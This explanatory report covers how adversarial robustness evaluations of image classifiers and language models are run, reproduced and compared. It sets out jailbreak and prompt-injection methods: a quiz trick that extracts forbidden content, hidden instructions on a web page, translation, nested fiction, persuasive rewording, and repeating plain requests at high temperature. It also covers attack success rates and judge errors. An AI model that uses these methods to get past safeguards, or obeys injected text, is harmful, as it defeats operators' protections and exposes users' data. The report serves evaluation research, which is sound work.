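# Reproducibility and Independence of Adversarial Robustness Evaluations for AI Models

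## What is an adversarial robustness evaluation, and what makes one reproducible or independent?

An adversarial robustness evaluation measures how well an AI model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. Most tests of AI models count good answers to ordinary questions, but an adversarial evaluation usually reports an attack success rate, which is the percentage of attempts that succeed or of attack goals that are achieved. Most models tested today are large language models, which reply to text with text, or agents, which are language models with tools for reading email, browsing the web or running code. Developers publish attack success rates when they release a model, and security companies publish them when they are selling a defence.

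Many of these figures concern one of two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. For example, suppose a bookshop has told its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The chatbot refuses when a customer asks who the murderer was. The same customer then asks for a quiz, with an answer key, for people who have finished the book, and the chatbot names the murderer in the key.

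In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in something the model reads. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise a recipe from a web page, and the page's author has added a line, in white type on a white background, asking any AI reader to finish with a poem about turnips. The agent adds the poem to its summary. The poem is harmless, but an attacker could use the same method in an email to make an agent forward the user's whole inbox. A language model takes in the user's request and the text of the page as one stream of words, and it has no reliable way to tell which words carry authority. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an injection, so a low success rate for one kind of attack is little evidence of a low rate for the other.

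### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose the bookshop's owner wants to know how often her chatbot gives endings away. She starts with a threat model, which sets out who the attackers are, what they want, what they know and can access, and how many tries they get. Her attackers are customers who can only type into the chat window, which researchers call black-box access. At the other extreme is white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) rejects artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the model more robust. Limiting the number of tries is reasonable if the shop bans customers after ten odd questions, but not if the tester just ran out of patience.

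Then she needs attack goals, such as the endings of fifty novels, and attacks to pursue them. She could put a fixed set of trick questions to every chatbot on the market. This is a static benchmark, which is cheap and makes comparison easy, but a developer can train against the questions once they are public. Or she could hire someone to read the refusals and rework the questions until one gets through. This is an adaptive attack, which is closer to what a determined customer would do.

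The target configuration is the exact system being attacked: the model version, the operator's standing instructions, the tools, and any safeguards, meaning protections outside the model such as a classifier that screens replies for spoilers. It also includes settings that may seem minor, such as the length at which a tester cuts off the model's reply. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that changing this length alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, at least under the crude word-matching checks used in earlier papers, which had not standardised the length.

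She also has to set an attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker gets at each goal before it counts as a failure, and choose a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether a reply counts as a success. The judge may have to classify a broad hint about the butler, or a confident answer that names the wrong murderer. Mazeika and colleagues count a reply as a success if it is a clear attempt at the forbidden task, even a bad one, because they want to test the model's safety measures separately from its competence.

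The last step is reporting the attack's success rate. If the attacker gets ten tries at each of the fifty endings, and 25 of the 500 tries succeed, spread over 20 novels, the owner can truthfully report that 5% of attempts succeeded or that the attacker achieved 40% of the goals.

### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers had been evaluating adversarial robustness for about a decade before chatbots became a concern, and most of that experience was discouraging. Around 2013, they discovered adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that still make a neural network misclassify them. Researchers then proposed many defences, most of them with a table showing that their own attacks on the defence had failed.

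The standard white-box attack on a classifier uses its gradient, which shows how small changes to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker changes the image slightly in the direction that most increases the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Athalye and colleagues noticed that many new defences only disrupted the gradient calculation. Some added a step with no usable gradient, others added randomness, and others added a computation so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. The classifier could still be fooled, but the usual attack could no longer find the images that fooled it. They called this obfuscated gradients and devised a workaround for each type, for instance replacing the step that had no usable gradient with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, or averaging over the randomness.

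They then re-tested the nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, each under the threat model its own authors had chosen. In one case, the original authors had dismissed a stronger attack on their randomised defence as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The two defences whose claims survived were both forms of adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on adversarial examples until it gets them right.

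Authors began trying harder to break their own defences, but this did not help much. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose authors had tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them without new techniques, mostly reducing their accuracy to that of a model with no defence. The original authors had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

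Together, the two papers at least partly broke 20 of 22 defences. That is not a failure rate for the whole field, since Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen to illustrate different ideas, though they say they did not select on the outcome. But the defences came from papers that had passed peer review at the best venues, by authors who mostly published their code and had no product to sell. Researchers could have produced this record honestly. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, so showing that it holds means ruling out every attack, and the person who built it is badly placed to imagine the one that works.

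Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wrote that it had become "very difficult to judge the value of a new defense without an independent test". They proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to tune, which removes the risk of bad tuning. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower.

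AutoAttack then became the standard test for the public leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). The maintainers run the test themselves instead of accepting the numbers reported in each paper, and the leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations by the later version of *RobustBench*. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop on each input, because these features tend to defeat standard attacks without adding real robustness. AutoAttack flags its own results when they look unreliable, and outsiders can submit adaptive attacks. If one of these lowers a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard also shows the lower figure. Accepting outside attacks matters because Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

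None of this solved the underlying problem, though it did give the field a way to find out that a defence does not work. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up in tests but scales poorly, does not carry over from one threat model to another and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

### Why language models are harder to test in common

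The shared test for image classifiers rests on a very narrow definition of an attack. Take an image *x* with the correct label *y*, and a classifier *f*. On the best-known RobustBench leaderboard, an attack succeeds if it finds a change *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, with no entry of *δ* larger than 8/255.

The attacker may change each colour value in the image by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, and succeeds if the classifier's label changes. Every attacker has the same limit and the dataset supplies the correct labels, so deciding whether an attack succeeded takes no judgement.

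Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, give the matching definition for a jailbreak. For a harmful goal *G*, the attacker has to find a prompt *P* such that

JUDGE(LLM(*P*), *G*) = True, where *P* may be any sequence of tokens of any length.

Tokens are the word fragments that language models process. The second definition sets no limit on the size of the change because there is no original input to change. It also uses a judge, whose verdict can be disputed, instead of comparing two labels as the first definition does.

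*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes further differences. Image researchers mostly worked on open models with white-box access, whereas much work on language models targets proprietary systems without access to their internals. Developers also disagree about what a model should refuse, so a benchmark that counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure may be penalising a design choice.

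The loss of a simple sanity check is probably the most serious of these differences. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with another one, so an unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed. If it fails, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that language models offer no such check. When they wrote in early 2025, automated attacks often had success rates well below 100% even against undefended models, and did worse than human jailbreakers. A low attack success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

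The image researchers' definition of robustness is tidy but limited, so a test that everyone can repeat may still measure the wrong thing. Croce and colleagues concede that resisting small pixel changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) goes further, arguing that AutoAttack at the 8/255 setting alters images so heavily that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, which would make the attacks poor models of a real threat.

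Four benchmarks for language models come up again and again, and each standardises a different part of the evaluation.

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench because results from earlier papers were hard to compare; they counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that include an image, with 100 set aside for development and 410 for the final test. An attack method generates test cases for each behaviour, the target model replies, and a judge scores the replies. For most behaviours the judge is an open model that the researchers trained for the purpose, since a proprietary judge can change without notice. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and found that no attack worked on every model and no model withstood every attack.

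JailbreakBench is smaller and emphasizes record-keeping more. It pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless requests on the same topics, to catch models that score well by refusing everything. It also archives the prompts that worked, the replies and the verdicts. To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 examples. Simple word-matching agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while the best candidate, a Llama 3 model, agreed 90.7% of the time.

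StrongREJECT focuses on grading. It gives the model a set of forbidden questions, and an automated grader scores each reply on whether it refuses and on how specific and convincing it is. A jailbreak that produces vague replies therefore gets a low score.

AgentDojo tests indirect prompt injection. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated settings, such as an office, a bank and a travel service, and plants hostile instructions in the data the agent's tools return. Code then checks the simulated environment to determine whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded.

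A benchmark with a fixed list of goals can be used for static or adaptive testing. Replaying JailbreakBench's archived prompts against a new model is a static test, while working out fresh attacks on that model for the same 100 behaviours is an adaptive one. Chao and colleagues warn that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on how often a defence would fail in the worst case.

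### Re-running, reproducing and replicating

A developer that runs its own test twice and gets the same number has shown that the test is stable, but nobody else has checked the result. Reproduction means that someone other than the original authors gets the same result with the same method and materials. Replication means that someone else tests the same claim with new materials or a new method.

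One of the nine ICLR defences shows that a result can be reproducible even when the conclusion readers would draw from it is false. Its developers combined a new way of encoding colours in the classifier with adversarial training, and reported 80% accuracy under their own attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the same attack and also got 80%. They then ran a better attack and got 30%, which was lower than adversarial training achieved without the new encoding.

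Reproduction is still useful because it catches errors and misreporting. It also gives a replicator a known starting point, so that when the new result differs, everybody can see which change made the difference. Reproduction requires the exact prompts, model version and settings, as well as the attempt budget and the judge. Chao and colleagues complain that much jailbreak research withholds its prompts, keeps its code closed or depends on commercial models that keep changing. Replication can do without the original prompts, but it needs a claim precise enough to test, unlike "Our model is highly resistant to jailbreaks." Athalye and colleagues give a good example of a testable claim: 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access who can change each colour value by at most 0.031 (on a scale from 0 to 1).

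### Who runs the test

Independence is usually described by the evaluator's relationship to the developer. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. In a second-party evaluation, a contractor tests it at the developer's request. In a third-party evaluation, the tester is an outsider whom the developer neither pays nor directs. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls independent third-party evaluation a cornerstone of accountability. It argues that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when customers use a model in settings the developers never considered.

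Labels such as "third party" are convenient, but they combine at least four separate questions: who pays for the test, who grants access to the system, who chooses the attacks, goals and judge, and who decides whether and how the results are published. A university group might use its own money and its own attacks, yet get access to an unreleased model only by signing an agreement that lets the developer review the paper before publication. The group is then independent in its funding and choice of attacks, but depends on the developer for access and publication. Calling it a third party hides this difference, which is what readers most need to know.

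Athalye and colleagues do well on all four. Their funding came from the National Science Foundation, Qualcomm and the Hewlett Foundation, none of which was selling the defences under test. Only four of the nine defences had complete source code available, so the team implemented the rest themselves. They also designed the attacks and published their findings. RobustBench is a slightly more mixed case. Its maintainers test classifiers independently of the people who built them, but the standard test is AutoAttack, which two of the maintainers invented. That seems a mild conflict of interest, since anyone may submit a stronger attack.

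A test can be reproducible without being independent. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the HarmBench benchmark and a defence called R2D2 in the same paper. R2D2 trains a model against an automated attack called GCG. On HarmBench, GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two Llama 2 models. The researchers released the benchmark openly and reported that the gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, but the result is still first-party because they designed both the defence and the test.

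It is also common for a finding to be independent but not reproducible. For example, someone with no ties to a developer gets past a chatbot's refusals and reports it, but nobody can repeat the result. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave further details to an open text box. Developers told them that to fix a problem they need the model's version, how the person accessed it, and the location. Without those details, it may be impossible for anyone, including the developer, to check the finding.

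## What does an attack success rate measure, and when can two be compared?

In the bookshop's test, the owner could truthfully report that 5% of attempts succeeded or that the attacker achieved 40% of the goals. If the attacker used the same ten tricks on each of the fifty novels, and the best trick worked on nine of them, she could also report that the strongest trick succeeded 18% of the time. These figures all come from the same 500 replies, and researchers call each of them an attack success rate. If a rival shop advertises a rate of 10%, nobody can tell whose chatbot resists attacks better without knowing which of these figures the rival calculated and which tricks its attacker tried.

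### An estimate of a probability

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) work out when comparing attack success rates makes sense. They all work for Microsoft, which sells AI models, but anyone can check their arithmetic, and they ran their experiments on open models.

An attack success rate is an estimate, from a sample, of an underlying quantity that Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. They draw an analogy with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Doctors want to know whether future patients would do better on the new treatment, and the trial's percentages are only evidence about that.

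To define this probability, a tester has to specify the success criteria, the distribution of goals, and the conditions of the attack. For the bookshop, the success criteria are the rules for what counts as giving away an ending, applied perfectly. The judge is only a stand-in for them. The distribution of goals describes which endings attackers go after and how often, and the fifty novels are a sample from it. The conditions cover the rest of the threat model, including the number of tries, and the methods the attackers use. For a single reply, the attack success probability is

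*α* = P(*s*(*L*(*P*); *P*) = 1), with *P* drawn from the distribution of goals.

Here *P* is a request, *L*(*P*) is the system's reply, and *s* equals 1 if the reply really meets the success criteria.

Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that together make a comparison of two rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. A doctor would not compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, however many patients were in the trials. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its own probability. If either condition fails, a bigger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

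A definition of misbehaviour must be relevant to safety as well as precise. A tester could define misbehaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

Running an identical test on both systems also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer has trained the new version of a model on the benchmark's questions, the test measures something different in that version than in the old one. Conversely, a fair test of a Canadian chatbot needs different questions in French and English, with the same definition of failure in both.

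### More tries, higher rates

The number of tries is the easiest condition to overlook. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The attacker achieves the goal unless every attempt fails, so

P(at least one success in *K* tries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

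If *p* is 0.01, the attacker's chance of success is 1% with one try, about 60% with 90 tries and about 98% with 392. The model is equally vulnerable in all three cases. One developer's system card, which reports its tests of a model at release, might therefore give a much lower success rate than a competitor's only because its attackers made fewer tries.

The number 392 comes from a published comparison. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model selects words, such as temperature, which controls how random the selection is. They sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, making 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed only that one. They compared this with GCG, the automated attack that HarmBench's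 researchers used to train their R2D2 defence. GCG refined a string of characters to add to each request over 500 steps, but Huang and colleagues then generated only one reply with the final string. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

It may be, but we can't tell from these numbers. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the first figure estimates how often at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the second estimates how often a single reply succeeds. A fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 tries, using the strings it produced before the final one.

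They repeated the experiment with 49 replies to each request under every setting. On the 13B model, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time under every setting except the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the temperature.

This is possible because very different patterns can produce the same average. An average success probability of 20% across 100 requests could mean that 20 of them always work and the other 80 never do, in which case extra tries leave the rate at 20%. It could also mean that every request works one time in five, in which case nearly all of them will work at least once in 49 tries. Raising the temperature moved Llama 2 towards the second pattern. Many requests became less likely to work, but others that had practically never worked began to work occasionally. So the formula applies to one goal at a time,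 and a reader can't put a published average into it to find the rate for more tries.

Repeated tries without a jailbreak also make a much stronger baseline than jailbreak researchers tend to use. In a 2024 comparison, Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, counting a method as successful on a request if any of roughly 50 tries worked. Their baseline was a single try at each request without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues put each of the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had published to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, still without a jailbreak. The judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

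The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable. The repeated requests also ran at a temperature of 2.0, twice the highest that Huang and colleagues tried. Still, anyone who reports a jailbreak's best result from 50 tries ought to show that it succeeds more often than making the plain request 50 times.

It would help if researchers had agreed names for these quantities. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one try works, while the paper that introduced a jailbreak called GPTFuzzer uses the same label for the success rate of the best single attack template. The bookshop's three figures illustrate the main alternatives:

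| Quantity | Question it answers | Bookshop's result |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate | How often does a single try succeed? | 5% |
| Top 1 of *K* | For what share of goals does at least one of *K* tries succeed? | 40% |
| Best single attack | On what share of goals does the strongest attack work? | 18% |

The 18% probably overstates how well the trick works, since the owner picked the winner after seeing the results. The trick would probably do a little worse on fifty new novels. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, show that the average, best and combined rates can differ widely even within one family of attacks, and ask researchers to publish all three.

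The letter *k* needs a definition because papers use it differently. It usually means the number of attempts an attacker gets, so the success rate rises with *k*. But in *The Great Pretender* (2026), a higher *k* means a stricter test, which screens out prompts that worked once by luck, so the rate falls.

### Requests that are not really forbidden

The 83% is also partly due to the requests. Chu and colleagues took 16 categories of forbidden use from the policies of large AI companies and wrote ten requests for each. When they gave these requests to the models once, with no jailbreak, between 31% and 52% succeeded, depending on the model. In some categories the rate was above 80%. Either the models had almost no safeguards in those areas, or many of the requests were reasonable to answer.

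Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and concluded that the second explanation was often right. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and it is hard to see which rule a helpful answer would break. They also checked all ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline. Several only ask whether the model can do something the policy forbids, without asking it to do so.

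Chu and colleagues reported that this category had the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, even though OpenAI explicitly bans it. That rate mostly reflects how the researchers phrased their questions, rather than a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

Success rates are also hard to compare between categories, because nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests. If a model fails 60% of the tests on fraud and 20% of those on violence, it may be worse at refusing fraud, or the fraud requests may be milder. The comparison works if the testers sample both sets from real user requests, because the rates then show how often the deployed system misbehaves in each category.

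### Mistakes by the judge

Suppose now that two testers use the same well-chosen requests and the same number of tries. Their rates still depend on the judge. A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and two numbers describe how often it avoids the first and commits the second. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. If a fraction *α* of replies are real successes, the judge correctly flags TPR·*α* of all replies and wrongly flags FPR·(1 − *α*). The expected measured rate (for one reply per request) is the sum:

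E(ASR) = TPR·*α* + FPR·(1 − *α*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally vulnerable, each with *α* = 0.5, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. To see how, take 100 replies from each, of which 50 are real successes:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes the judge flags | 38 of 50 (TPR 0.76) | 45 of 50 (TPR 0.90) |
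| Failed attacks the judge flags | 8 of 50 (FPR 0.16) | 15 of 50 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but it mostly misses successful attacks on A and mostly raises false alarms on B. A buyer who read only the last row would choose A because of these errors.

A judge's overall accuracy therefore limits the size of the error in a measured attack success rate but doesn't determine its direction. The best judge in the JailbreakBench comparison agreed with human experts 90.7% of the time. If the experts were correct, a rate measured with that accuracy could be up to about nine percentage points too high or too low, depending on whether the judge mistook failed attacks for successes or successful attacks for failures.

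False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If attacks on a model truly succeed 1% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected measured rate is 5.9%, most of it false alarms. Halving the true rate would lower the measured rate only to 5.4%. Comparing two very low rates therefore requires a very accurate judge, or people who check every reported success by hand.

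Some judges make more mistakes on one model than on another. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) noticed that both of their judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for a harmful reply, which rarely happened with other models. In the same paper, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Some disagreements between judges arise from different definitions of success rather than mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes such differences among six commonly used judges.

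A tester who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

*α* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B, the correct value for both. But the correction only works if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the test replies as on the replies used to check it.

A benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons shows how badly this assumption can fail. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its automated judge, when checked against human verdicts, missed 16.4% of violating replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those error rates carried over to the benchmark, the judge should have flagged at least 37.9% of replies, even if every one were safe. It flagged only 11.08% of replies to plain requests and 18.65% of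 replies to jailbreaks, so correcting for the error rates would give impossible violation rates of minus 59% and minus 42%.

So the judge must have raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than in the check, and nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results. The check used 859 replies to only 15 requests, and one person labelled most of the replies, so it may have contained harder cases. Maple and colleagues caution against treating their absolute rates as precise and instead grade each system relative to a reference system. They concede that this removes only the errors that all systems share.

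### One set of attacks under three judges

Allowing more tries can magnify the effect of a judge's errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks as successful. If the attacker gets 50 tries at each goal and the false alarms are independent, a model that never misbehaved would still have a measured success rate of about 39.5% (1 − 0.99^50), because the judge would flag at least one try for that share of goals.

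Nguyen and colleagues, at the University of Oldenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, also tested how much such choices matter. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and judged the results in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second was a classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained for their own study. The third was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which followed StrongREJECT's grading instructions.

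These are the success rates across all three models for three of the attacks, with the average for all eight:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Placing the request inside layers of fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Rewording the request persuasively | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
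| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the strongest of the eight attacks under the first two judges and the weakest under the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies to it, and 31 only translated the request back into English. A reply like that contains no refusal, so it passes the keyword test, but it is no use to an attacker.

The classifier gave the translation attack a much higher success rate than Qwen3-30B did, and the fictional attack a much lower one. Neither judge was consistently stricter, so no single conversion factor would turn one column of the table into another.

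The researchers then changed the number of tries for two attacks on Vicuna, using Qwen3-30B as the judge. At first, DeepInception got one reply per request, while the other attack, which repeatedly rewrites a request, could run five separate searches of up to five rounds each. Rewriting had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception. When both attacks got at most five replies per request, DeepInception's rate was 66% and rewriting's was 16%. This limit also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the number of tries was not the only thing that changed. Rewriting also needs extra model calls to rewrite the requests, so equal numbers of replies do not mean equal effort.

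DeepInception's result also shows why readers should not put an average success rate into the formula for repeated tries. If each request had a 32% chance of success on every try, five tries would have achieved about 85% of the goals. They achieved 66%, probably because some requests were much harder than others.

In a last experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times with no jailbreak, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. When they had sent each request once, none succeeded under any judge. With 100 tries, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the true rate at about 42%. This is well below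 the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues found with different requests and a higher temperature, but it supports their point that repetition alone can get past a refusal.

These percentages are weak evidence about the AI systems people use today, because all three models are small, and Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023. The researchers had no independent human labels, so they couldn't measure each judge's accuracy. They ran the full experiment once, without significance tests, and Qwen3-30B helped steer two of the attacks it later judged. But they were testing whether changing the judge or the number of tries can reverse a ranking, and each change did so in their experiment.

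### Matched comparisons and single examples

The MLCommons benchmark is a good attempt at a fair comparison, despite the problems with its judge. Maple and colleagues gave each of eight systems the same 264 requests, first plainly and then rewritten as jailbreaks, and used the same judge for both. They report the difference between the two failure rates, which they call the resilience gap, so that a jailbreak isn't blamed for failures that would have happened anyway. The gap averaged 7.57 percentage points.

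Three of the eight systems had a negative gap, meaning the judge flagged fewer of their replies under attack than without one. Those systems may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused them, or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand the replies. The data don't show which explanation is correct, and only the first would be a reason to trust the systems more.

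Maple and colleagues warn against concluding from the benchmark's two versions that models had become much harder to jailbreak, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The previous version reported an average gap of 19.8 points, and the gap among the three smaller systems in the new version was about 21 points.

Readers can seldom correct for such differences. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Even a researcher who has the data usually can't correct a comparison afterwards unless the testers recorded every attempt in detail. With that record, anyone could recalculate the rate for one try or for fifty, or apply a better judge to the old replies.

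None of this is necessary when a test is only meant to show that something can go wrong, as in much red-teaming, where people attack a system to find its faults. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an existence proof and exempt it from their argument. When the bookshop's customer got the murderer's name out of the chatbot by asking for a quiz, the owner learned of a fault she could start fixing immediately. She needs a success rate only if she wants to claim that her chatbot is safer than the rival's, or safer than it was last month.

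## Do published robustness results hold up when other people test them?

Suppose the rival bookshop publishes everything behind its advertised 10%: the requests, the tricks, the number of tries, the judge and every reply. A sceptic could check the figure by running the same tricks again, showing the shop's replies to a different judge, or hiring someone to attack the chatbot with tricks of their own. Researchers have done all three with published results for language models. When they re-ran an attack, they usually got close to the published rate. When they changed the judge, the rate often changed a lot. Most defences failed when researchers brought in an attacker the developers hadn't chosen.

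### Running the same attack again

Rebuilding a published jailbreak by hand is slow, so Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to do it in *Jailbreak Foundry*. One agent turned each paper into a plan, another wrote the code, and a third checked the code line by line against the plan. The agents rebuilt 30 attacks, taking an average of 28 minutes for each. They could consult the original researchers' code for 22 of the attacks but had only the paper for the other eight.

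Fang and colleagues then ran each attack on a model from its original paper, usually GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and matched the requests, settings and judge as closely as they could. For three attacks, they used GPT-4o in place of human judges. On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rate was 0.26 percentage points higher than the published rate.

This sounds almost perfect, but a mean hides errors that go in opposite directions. If one rebuilt attack comes out 20 points too high and another 20 points too low, their mean deviation is zero and both are badly off. The actual deviations ran from 16 points too low to 20 points too high:

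| Gap between rebuilt and published rate | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| 5 points or less | 18 |
| More than 5 and up to 10 points | 6 |
| More than 10 points | 6 |

Fang and colleagues put the average gap at 5.7 points, ignoring its direction, which is a much better guide to what someone re-running a single attack should expect.

Their procedure also pushed the mean upwards. Whenever a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, a longer-running agent tried to repair the code, and the researchers kept the repaired version if it did at least as well. They did this for six attacks, five of which improved. Nobody reworked the four attacks that exceeded the published rate by more than 10 points. Without the repairs, the mean would have been below zero. Repairing only the shortfalls is a sensible way to build a working set of attacks, because a large shortfall often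 means a bug, but it makes the mean a poor measure of how reproducible the original papers were.

The biggest overshoot was for an attack called SATA-MLM, which succeeded 68% of the time in its original paper and 88% of the time when rebuilt, partly because the new version retried more persistently after an invalid reply. The agents had improved the attack rather than reproduced it. Even a matching success rate doesn't guarantee that the attack is the same, and Fang and colleagues checked more than the rate for only a few of the 30. They spot-checked the behaviour of two attacks and audited the code of four.

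To measure how much the original code helped, they also compared versions of five attacks that the agents built from the paper alone with versions built from the paper and the code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers had reported 77.0%. For one complicated attack, using the code raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points. Papers often leave out details such as the default settings or how to format a prompt, so a tester who works only from the text may get a low rate and wrongly conclude that the original researchers exaggerated their results.

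The published rates in this sample look fairly accurate, with little sign of widespread fabrication or gross error. The sample was limited to attacks that researchers had tested on two popular sets of requests, mostly against OpenAI models.

Even a reproducible attack success rate can be a poor guide to a model's robustness, because success varies widely between attacks. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks against ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. The attacks had an average success rate of 29.5% on GPT-5.1, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model. Six of them never worked on it, while another worked 94% of the time. On the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the average was only 9.1% and half of the attacks never worked, but one worked 82% of the time.

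Someone who tested GPT-5.1 with only those six failed attacks could truthfully report a 0% success rate, and anyone who repeated the test would probably get the same result. Choosing the attacks with the best record on other models wouldn't reliably prevent this. The attack that reached 94% on GPT-5.1 succeeded every time on Qwen3-14B and never on GPT-OSS-120B. On GPT-4, attacks that use the model's replies to refine the next attempt did better than attacks that draw many variants and keep the best (71.5% against 45.0%), but on GPT-5.1 they did worse (26.8% against 50.9%).

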